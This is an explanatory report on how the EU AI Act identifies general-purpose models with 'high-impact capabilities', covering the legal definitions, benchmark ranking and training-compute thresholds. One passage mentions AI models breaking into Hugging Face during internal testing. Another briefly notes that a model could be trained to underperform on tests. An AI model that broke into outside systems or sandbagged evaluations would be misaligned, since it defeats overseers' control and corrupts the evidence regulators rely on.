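# High-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models: how to identify them and what evidence justifies the label

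## The label and the law behind it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The Act classes a model with such capabilities as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its provider, the company or body that develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market, has considerably more duties than other providers.

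Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, share some of it with businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, explains what the label adds. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks it may pose, track and report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider whose model meets the Act's threshold for training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet it, which can be before training ends. Companies that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk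 class.

### Basic concepts

A general-purpose AI model can do many different things competently, and other firms can build it into many different products. For example, the language model underneath a chatbot can translate a letter, repair a program and summarise a contract. A program that only looks for tumours in scans is not general-purpose, however good it is. The chatbot itself, with its website and filters, is an AI system, and the label applies to the model inside it. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the statutory definition, which excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market.

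A capability is something a model can do, while a tendency, which researchers often call a propensity, is something it is inclined to do. A model that could write a convincing fraudulent email but almost always refuses has the capability but not the tendency. The legal definition refers only to capabilities, so good behaviour alone does not keep a model out of the class.

Capability also differs from risk, which Article 3(2) defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the risk is small when only twenty vetted researchers have access to it and much larger when anyone with a credit card does. Safeguards, the number of users and the state of the world's defences all change the risk without changing what the model can do.

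A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be given the same test. A simple benchmark might be 500 chemistry questions worth one point each. HELM, a far broader benchmark from Stanford University, scores language models on seven metrics, including accuracy, robustness, bias and toxicity, so a benchmark result does not always measure capability.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. People often confuse this total with FLOPS, which is the number of operations per second. *Drawing Lines* (Bommasani, 2023) gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

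### How the articles fit together

The label depends on three linked definitions. Article 3(63) defines the general-purpose model. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that contain it.

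The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the current wording of the rule that turns the definitions into a classification. A model enters the class under paragraph 1(a) if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It can also enter under paragraph 1(b) if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under paragraph 2, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to keep the rule current by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts itself and that the Parliament or the Council can block.

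Paragraph 3 refers to the "thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but only paragraph 2 contains a number. Paragraph 1 mentions indicators and benchmarks without naming any. Anyone who wants to establish high-impact capabilities by testing a model therefore knows what the test has to show, but has no official test, list of comparison models or passing score.

The definitions are also circular. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the political deal behind the law, called them "tautologically structured" and predicted that providers would exploit the ambiguity to contest the label. The criticism has some force, because under Article 51(1)(a) nobody has to show that a model could cause harm. A model qualifies if it matches the most advanced models, and the Act assumes that systemic risk follows. A model could therefore earn the label for its translation,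 mathematics and programming before anyone had described how it might do large-scale damage.

There is a reasonable defence of this, based on the duties Article 55 attaches to the label. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. Most of these are duties to look for danger and be ready for it. A rule that decides who must investigate can rest on weaker evidence than a rule that bans a product, and it would make little sense to demand proof of a risk before requiring the assessment meant to discover it. The defence is weaker for the more expensive duties, such as security good enough to protect a model from theft, which apply whatever the assessment finds.

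A second difficulty is the word "specific" in Article 3(65). According to the same analysis, most of the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, including disinformation, privacy violations and help with weapons, had already appeared in smaller models. If only risks peculiar to the most advanced models count, a familiar harm that grows to systemic scale might fall outside the definition. The Commission takes a less strict view in its questions and answers. It says that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for instance through wide reach, and that it can designate them under Article 51(1)(b). That is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, but it doesn't fit the wording well.

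The exclusion of models still in development raises a different problem. In 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, Zhang Ying argued that the Act has a structural gap because its duties depend on a model reaching the market. Zhang's example was the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during internal testing. The Commission had already partly answered this in its questions and answers. Some duties also cover the development of a model that its provider means to sell, and Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from development. That answer does not help much with a model that a company never intends to release.

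According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, providers who follow neither an approved code of practice nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of compliance, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, noted that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. In practice that leaves the code of practice, which cannot settle which models get the label because the Commission's questions and answers put the classification criteria outside its scope.

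### What a good measure would have to predict

The Act's fullest statement on how to measure high-impact capabilities is in recital 111. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles; they guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 111 states that thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk" (quoted from *Recital 111*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the passage).

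This standard is demanding because a measure can track one of these properties well and another badly. A hard mathematics benchmark might rank models almost perfectly by mathematical ability, but it would be a poor guide to whether a high scorer can also draft a contract, and a worse one to whether it could help somebody make a weapon. Anyone who proposes a benchmark as the test for the label therefore needs separate evidence that its scores track breadth, ability on tasks outside the test, and potential for large-scale harm. The recital does not set a figure for "strong". A correlation of 0.9 with other capability tests would presumably count, but nobody has had to argue this in court.

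The recital also calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" as of the Act's entry into force, and it counts the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. It acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. A classification made at launch is in that sense provisional, because more evidence becomes available afterwards.

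### Where the term came from

The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people used them for and had no such tier. Makers of underlying models only had to cooperate with the firms that built on them. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, days before the Council, which represents the member states, settled its negotiating position. The Parliament had time to react, and its position of June 2023 put duties on all "foundation models", then the usual name for large models that others build on.

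The idea of treating the strongest models differently gained ground that autumn. In September, the think tank The Future Society published a blueprint for tiers, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). In October, Spain, which led the talks for the member states as holder of the Council's presidency, circulated a plan with a tier for "very capable foundation models", to be defined by computing power. Industry groups objected at once. In a joint statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum and three AI companies argued that compute has no bearing on risk and that any fixed threshold would need constant updating.

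By early November the label had changed from "very capable" to "high-impact". *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a note by the law firm Akin, described a Spanish proposal of 7 November for the Commission to use adversarial testing on "high-impact" models. The Parliament's two lead negotiators drafted a reply with four preliminary criteria and firm thresholds, according to the IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. France, Germany and Italy opposed the whole approach. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation", according to Stanford's research centre on foundation models (Stanford CRFM, 2023). By the end of November the talks had stalled.

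Stanford CRFM's compromise proposal of 1 December also had a "high-impact tier", but based it on a model's demonstrated effects in society. It suggested estimating these from measures such as the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, or people using those applications. Bommasani had argued for this approach two weeks earlier, pointing to the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts its strictest rules on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. He acknowledged that impact builds up only after release, which is too late to influence how a company develops the model.

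The deal of December 2023 kept the word "impact" but defined it by capability. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the press release that announced the deal, loosely described high-impact models as having capabilities and performance "well above the average". The final Act instead compares a model with the most advanced ones, which is a much harder test to pass, since a model can be far better than average and still well behind the leaders. Reach remains part of the definition of systemic risk and is among the grounds on which the Commission can designate a model. Stanford proposed a tier based on large measured effects on society, but the legislators did not adopt it, so "high-impact capabilities" should not be read that way.

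### Where matters stand

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists model classification and evaluation methodologies among the panel's subjects, so the missing tests of Article 51 fall within its remit.

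Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), the lawyer Mätzler wrote that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers with models in that class got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, confirmed the requests on 29 August. 虎嗅网 reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers,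 but the Commission has not published a full list.

The classification rule itself has not changed. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A web and news search on 6 December 2026 found no delegated act that changes the figure or adds benchmarks, which is good evidence that none exists but not official confirmation. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

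## What it means to match the most advanced models

Until the Commission adopts benchmarks for Article 51, anyone testing a model for high-impact capabilities has to work from the wording of Article 3(64). The model's capabilities must "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act does not specify which models those are or how close the match must be.

### How large the leading group is

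The definition refers to "models" in the plural, so a model is compared with a group rather than a single leader. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, though they do not bind providers. They treat having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models, which is easier than equalling the best model in the world, but they do not specify the size of the group. The closest thing to a number is a remark in the Commission's questions and answers that "a handful of companies" develop such models, but this describes early 2025 and sets no limit.

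In practice, a model only has to match the weakest of the most advanced models, because it has then matched one of them. But identifying the weakest requires first deciding which models count as most advanced, which the definition was supposed to determine.

This decision affects which models qualify, as scores from autumn 2026 show. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model, which Anthropic released in November, first of 74 with 65 points. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, gives Muse Ember 36 points and Meta's Muse Wonder 44. Claude Fable 5.2 qualifies under any sensible rule, but the two Meta models qualify under some rules and not others.

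| Possible rule | Cut-off | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Muse Wonder (44) | Muse Ember (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the top score | 58.5 | in | out | out |
| At least two-thirds of the top score | 43.3 | in | in | out |
| Above the median of comparable models | 40 | in | in | out |
| At least half the top score | 32.5 | in | in | in |

Nothing in the Act favours one row over another. Muse Wonder clears the two-thirds line by less than a point. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version on 27 October, yet a few weeks later it would miss the 90% line by half a point. The index measures useful work such as coding and scientific research, so a gap of 21 points between two models does not show how much more harm the better one could do. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn,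 Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) leaves the enforcement authority to choose the reference model, whose score serves as the cut-off, on legal, policy and risk grounds.

### Models that are not on the market

Some of the strongest models may never have left the laboratory. Article 3(63) excludes models still in development, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 2(8) also puts them outside the scope of the Act. If such a model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, it cannot be one of the most advanced ones, so a company's secret prototype does not raise the standard for everyone else. This is practical, since neither regulators nor rivals can compare a model with results they have never seen, but it means that "most advanced" refers to the best models on offer, even if better ones exist.

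In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything from the start of a model's large pre-training run onward as the same model, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A provider can therefore have duties for a model before other providers' models could be compared with it.

The Act can also cover internal use. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Article 3 of the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that runs its strongest model in a European office to write its software may therefore have placed the model on the market without selling it to anyone,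 but it probably has not if it keeps the model in California.

It is harder to decide whether a model sold only outside the EU should count for comparison. Its provider has no obligations under the Act, because "placing on the market" means the Union market. But the model is no longer a research prototype in any ordinary sense, so it seems to fit the definition of a general-purpose model. It should probably count, since its capabilities don't depend on where it is sold.

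### Every capability, some capabilities, or overall

No model would qualify if matching the most advanced models meant equalling the best recorded result on every capability. Artificial Analysis reported in October that six models each led at least one of the nine tests in the index. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two, and four other models on one each.

Requiring a match on only some capabilities would instead include too many models, because with enough tests, nearly every competent model will be among the best at something. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although it was 12 points behind the leader overall. Muse Ember matched Muse Wonder on a test of workplace automation but trailed it by eight points on the index.

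A model's dangerous abilities can be confined to one field. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for applying the label to ESM3, a biology model, and cites recital 110 of the AI Act, which lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. Such a model could be at the frontier of protein design and unable to draft a contract. But it would first have to qualify as general-purpose, and the paper acknowledges that the Act is ambiguous about biological models. The European Commission's guidelines make the case harder to argue. Under their indicative test, a general-purpose model is trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, but a model that does only a narrow set of tasks does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

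The remaining option is overall capability, which best fits the emphasis on "generality" in recital 111. Its drawback is that somebody must choose the tests and decide how much each one counts. When Artificial Analysis replaced part of its set in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer publishes, or in this case planned to publish) widened from 3 points to 12. A rule covering every model within ten points of the leader would have included that model before the change and excluded it afterwards. The choice of tests would therefore be a legal decision as much as a technical one. An overall score is still a sensible default, and the Commission could use its power to designate individual models to cover narrow but dangerous ones.

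### Whose record, and under what conditions

The word "recorded" implies that somebody tested the leading models and kept the results, but the Act does not identify who. A provider's own figures may count. If a provider disputes the label when it notifies the European Commission, the Commission asks for "actual or forecasted benchmark results" and strongly advises the provider to describe the tools and the length of input it expects the model to handle.

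Those details matter because a score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost roughly a tenth as much per task. The lower score is one point below Muse Ember's at maximum effort. The user's choice of effort setting could therefore determine whether the same model leads the world or falls well behind.

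The definition concerns what a model can do, so a fair comparison uses the best results that testers can get from each model. Those results can change after release, as noted in recital 111. Testers have had longer to learn how to use an older model, so a comparison on launch day can make a new one look weaker than it is.

### Whether the label can lapse

The standard also needs a rule for how the label applies as models improve. The label could cover only models that are among the most advanced now, so that a model loses it by falling far enough behind. It could instead be permanent, so that any model that once earned it keeps it. Or the standard could be a fixed level, roughly what the best models could do when the Act was passed in 2024. Every later model that reached that level would then qualify, even if most models could do the same.

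The European Commission's questions and answers support the moving-frontier reading. They apply the label to a model that is among the most advanced "at that point in time", and say that the set of such models may change with the state of the art and as society adapts to stronger models. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects the required level to change and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities".

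The procedures fit this interpretation less well. A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A provider whose model passed the compute threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but under Article 52(2) it makes this argument "with its notification", and the Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at that time. The guidelines describe no later opportunity for such a provider to argue that the frontier has moved past its model, and the amount of compute used to train a model never goes down. For most models the label will therefore remain once applied, at least until the Commission raises the threshold, even though the Commission's own explanation describes a moving frontier.

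### The case for ranking

Defining high-impact capabilities by rank means that legislators do not have to say in advance which abilities are dangerous, as they would with a threshold based on possible harm. It also keeps the number of covered models small enough to supervise. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the definition but accept that a legislator may limit the extra duties to certain models to spare small firms, draw a clear line or concentrate enforcement. They reject treating such a limit as a description of where systemic risk comes from. The ranking can describe the source of systemic risk only if certain factual claims are true.

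The most advanced models plausibly bring new risks. The first model able to do something dangerous will usually be one of the leaders, and nobody will have had much time to prepare. But the danger comes from reaching a new level of ability, and a model's rank is only a rough guide to that. A model that takes first place by a single point may not be able to do anything the previous leader could not.

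Models far from the frontier also cause harm. Hacker and colleagues mention image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures of others. In a study for the Commission's research service, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, a team led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy argues that wide use alone can make a less advanced model harmful to society. The definition therefore misses some risks. The Commission can fill part of the gap by designating models under *Annex XIII*, whose criteria include a model's size, training data and types of input and output. But it must still find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), which again requires comparing the model with the most advanced ones.

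Ranking also requires that models can be put in order, which is possible at least roughly. Although the nine tests had six different leaders, Hobbhahn and colleagues cite evidence that the relative rankings of machine-learning algorithms tend to hold across benchmarks, and no reasonable choice of tests is likely to put Muse Ember above Claude Fable 5.2. The order of models with similar scores is much less certain. The top three models in October had 58, 57 and 55 points, and a modest change in the weights could have rearranged them. Ranking can therefore support a broad leading group, but it cannot justify a sharp cutoff between similar models.

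The weakest claim is that society adapts to older models, though it is certainly true of some dangers. Once a model can find flaws in common software, companies can use it to repair their own programs, and a year later the same model will find less to exploit. But the release of a better model does not make defenders work faster. Old capabilities also become cheaper, which puts them in more hands. Artificial Analysis reported that Muse Ember costs $0.14 per task on the index, against $6.95 for Muse Wonder, and scores eight points lower. The risk from a given capability can therefore keep rising long after the capability has become ordinary. Anyone claiming that society has adapted would have to show it separately for each danger, and a model's rank is no evidence of it.

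### Three test cases

In November 2026, the top score on the index rose from 58 to 65. A rule that covered every model within five points of the leader would have included Claude Opus 5.5 in October and excluded it in November. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem", in which a model loses its classification although neither its risks nor its uses have changed. A competitor's release might even be what frees the provider from its obligations. A wider margin only postpones the problem. A ratchet, which keeps every model in the class once it has entered, avoids the problem but makes the list ever longer, and many of the models on it will eventually be too weak to justify the paperwork.

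Hacker and colleagues argue that during a plateau in AI progress it becomes unclear which models count as most advanced. But if many companies catch up during the plateau, all their models match the most advanced in the ordinary sense of the word, and the class grows from a few models to dozens. That may well be right, since if one model with a dangerous ability deserves scrutiny, thirty deserve it more. A long plateau is a problem for the appeal to adaptation, however, because society would have years to adjust to a fixed set of capabilities, yet every model at the frontier would keep the label because nothing had overtaken it. A model's rank depends on how fast AI develops, which can differ greatly from how fast defences improve.

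The third case is an old open-weight model that stays in use. In October the best open-weight models then available scored 32, less than half of Claude Fable 5.2's score a few weeks later. Suppose a model like these had carried the label at release and then lost it. People would still have their copies, and the European Commission observes that they can remove safeguards more easily from an open model. The provider would no longer have to evaluate the model or report serious incidents, and could regain the open-source exemption from some documentation duties.

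Keeping the label would have a limited effect, because a provider cannot recall files that thousands of people have downloaded. Most of the value of the duties lies before release. Incident reports would still be useful afterwards, however, and so would new evaluations as testers found better ways to use the model. If the label depended on a moving frontier, both duties would end when newer models pulled ahead, regardless of how many people still used the old one.

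### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Hacker and colleagues dispute the assumption, made so far in this section, that matching the most advanced models is enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. They concede that Article 51(1), which classifies a model if it meets "any of the following conditions", seems to make high-impact capabilities sufficient. But they argue from the purpose and structure of the Act that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient. In their analysis, a model must also meet the separate definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). If capability were enough, a model with near-perfect guardrails would get the label even though it posed no systemic risk.

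The plain reading is more convincing. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a model "shall be classified" if it meets either condition, and the first requires only high-impact capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's copy of Recital 111 says that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". The Act therefore treats a model with these capabilities as presenting systemic risk, without requiring anyone to establish the risk separately.

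The guardrails example also conflicts with the European Commission's guidelines, in which the Commission rejects safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the class. A model with good safeguards still has the dangerous capability, and its provider has to keep the safeguards working.

Article 52(2) also supports Hacker and colleagues' position. It lets a provider argue that, "exceptionally", a model that meets the compute threshold does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provision is partly meant to let providers show that a model trained with a lot of compute turned out to be mediocre. But the European Commission also accepts that a model might have high-impact capabilities and still pose no systemic risk. Such capabilities are therefore enough to put a model in the class unless the provider establishes an exception, and the duties apply while the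 Commission considers the argument. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

The disagreement would matter most if older models became dangerous too. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose a two-year-old model helps an attacker about as much as the newest one. On their reading, that risk would not count as systemic, however high it was, and the newest model would not get the label if it posed no other systemic risk. On the plain reading, the newest model would still get the label because its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

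## Training compute as a substitute for measured capability

The Act has no official test of whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so it relies on training compute, which a provider can calculate before the model exists. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. An authority can then treat the model as having those capabilities until the provider shows otherwise.

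A model trained with less compute than the presumption requires can still have high-impact capabilities, and in the European Commission's view its provider has the extra duties from the moment it does. But the Commission also says that, until a delegated act adds other criteria, providers have to notify it only if a model meets a compute threshold. A company that matched the most capable models using 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have the extra duties but would not have to notify the Commission. The official summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page describes a broader duty to notify, which applies when a model meets the compute threshold "or high-impact capabilities".

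### What counts, and how to estimate it

The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates its parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts). The total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

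When providers count training compute, they can leave out the compute used for evaluations, for failed experiments that only taught the staff something, and for generating synthetic data that anyone can download. They can also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and any larger "parent" model from which the new model learns.

The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, training a small language model took 370,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and the Commission assumes the chips reached half that speed. The total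 is just over 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture-based method needs only the model's size and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. As each token passes through the model, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token. The table applies the formula to three models from 2024 whose developers published the inputs: Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

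| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | one third |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | just under four-fifths |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, gives 3.8 × 10^25 for the Llama model and 7.9 × 10^24 for Qwen. The Qwen figure differs slightly because the model actually has 72.7 billion parameters.

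DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of them for each token. The Commission offers the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends counting only the active parameters. This is the right choice, since the others are not used in the arithmetic for a given token. Counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the threshold, while counting only the active parameters gives a third of the threshold.

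Adding the permitted 30% error to the training compute estimate for Qwen2.5-72B gives 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the 10^25 threshold, so an honest provider could end up on either side of it. The formula behind the estimate also leaves out any private synthetic data, which would raise the total. Erben and colleagues examined 23 estimates and found that the hardware and architecture methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean.

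### The case for compute

The main advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to benchmark. Chips are expensive, so companies have to plan how they will use them. According to Erben and colleagues, developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will pass the threshold. (Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large dataset.) A regulator can therefore hear about a model months before anyone can test it.

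Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title, call compute the most suitable current metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. They say that it is available early, correlates with capability and risk, and can be verified by outsiders. For instance, a cloud company's billing records can show roughly how much computing a customer bought. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent endorsements.

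Compute is also hard to manipulate. A provider could train or prompt a model to do badly on a test and restore its abilities later, but cutting training compute usually makes the model worse. And because compute is expensive, most small firms fall below the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimated that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, while the European Commission estimated tens of millions of euros in early 2025.

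Training compute correlates with capability, but how strongly depends on how capability is measured. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models, in which models trained with more compute are better at predicting the next token. Compute correlates less strongly with average benchmark results, though still well enough to be used in forecasts, and it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. It is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is broadly capable, but poor evidence that it can do any particular dangerous thing. The European Commission describes compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when explaining the separate 10^23 FLOP test for whether a model is general-purpose.

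### Better algorithms and better data

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and did at least as well on most general benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far stronger model from 2025, took 3.4 × 10^25. Both figures are rough, but they show that training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability unless you also know when the model was built.

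Defenders reply that companies spend their efficiency gains on bigger models. Erben and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If everyone adopts the same efficiency techniques, the largest runs will still produce the best models, and a regulator can keep up by moving the threshold. This works well for companies with similar know-how and large budgets, but badly for a company with few chips and excellent engineers. DeepSeek was roughly in that position when it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, while Meta used 16,384 for the Llama model.

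Better data has a similar effect. In an experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers used high-quality synthetic data to raise a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 45% to 68%. The extra training took about 2% of the original compute. Such gains are arguably narrow, since small models still seem unable to reason flexibly across subjects, and the label is supposed to depend on general capability. This is a good reason to discount gains in school mathematics, but a weaker one if the narrow skill is dangerous.

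Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several models from their benchmark scores and compared the estimates with the known figures. Qwen2.5-72B was trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice its actual total. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this gap could be noise. The estimate for the older DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

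These results also complicate enforcement. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the provider may have under-reported it. But this check would also flag honest providers that use efficient training methods.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's total, so a student with a low official total can have abilities that took a lot of compute to develop.

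Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens of private training data, and the company trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the data requires 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The official total is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, although the student's abilities come from a teacher trained with ten times the threshold.

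It would be hard to count a teacher model's training compute fairly toward a student's total. One dataset that Erben and colleagues cite drew on 17 models, many from companies that do not disclose their compute, and nobody knows how much of each teacher's compute to assign to a student. A student also usually remains weaker than its teacher, so if the teacher is on sale in the EU, the stronger model already has the high-impact label.

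That defence fails when a company does not release the teacher model. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to teach a smaller model that it released first. Epoch AI estimated Behemoth's training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while it was still in training. A model taught by an unreleased one could be among the best on the market, and its compute total would not show this.

### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

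After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on worked examples added only about 1% to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the training compute for its reasoning model R1, released in early 2025, on training after pre-training, and the model's reasoning improved far more than that share would suggest.

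The legal definition already counts compute used for reinforcement learning towards the cumulative total, so the total will rise as companies use more of it. The European Commission also expects providers of models that start below the threshold to monitor compute throughout the model's life, in case later training causes the total to exceed it.

The simple formula can miss much of this work, however, because it can leave out the compute a model uses to generate the attempts it learns from. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it about 10^11, so counting only the training would omit more than 99% of the compute. Hardware records would include both. But even an exact count would not capture how much a model gains from post-training that is effective but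 uses little compute, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques can improve the capabilities that matter for systemic risk.

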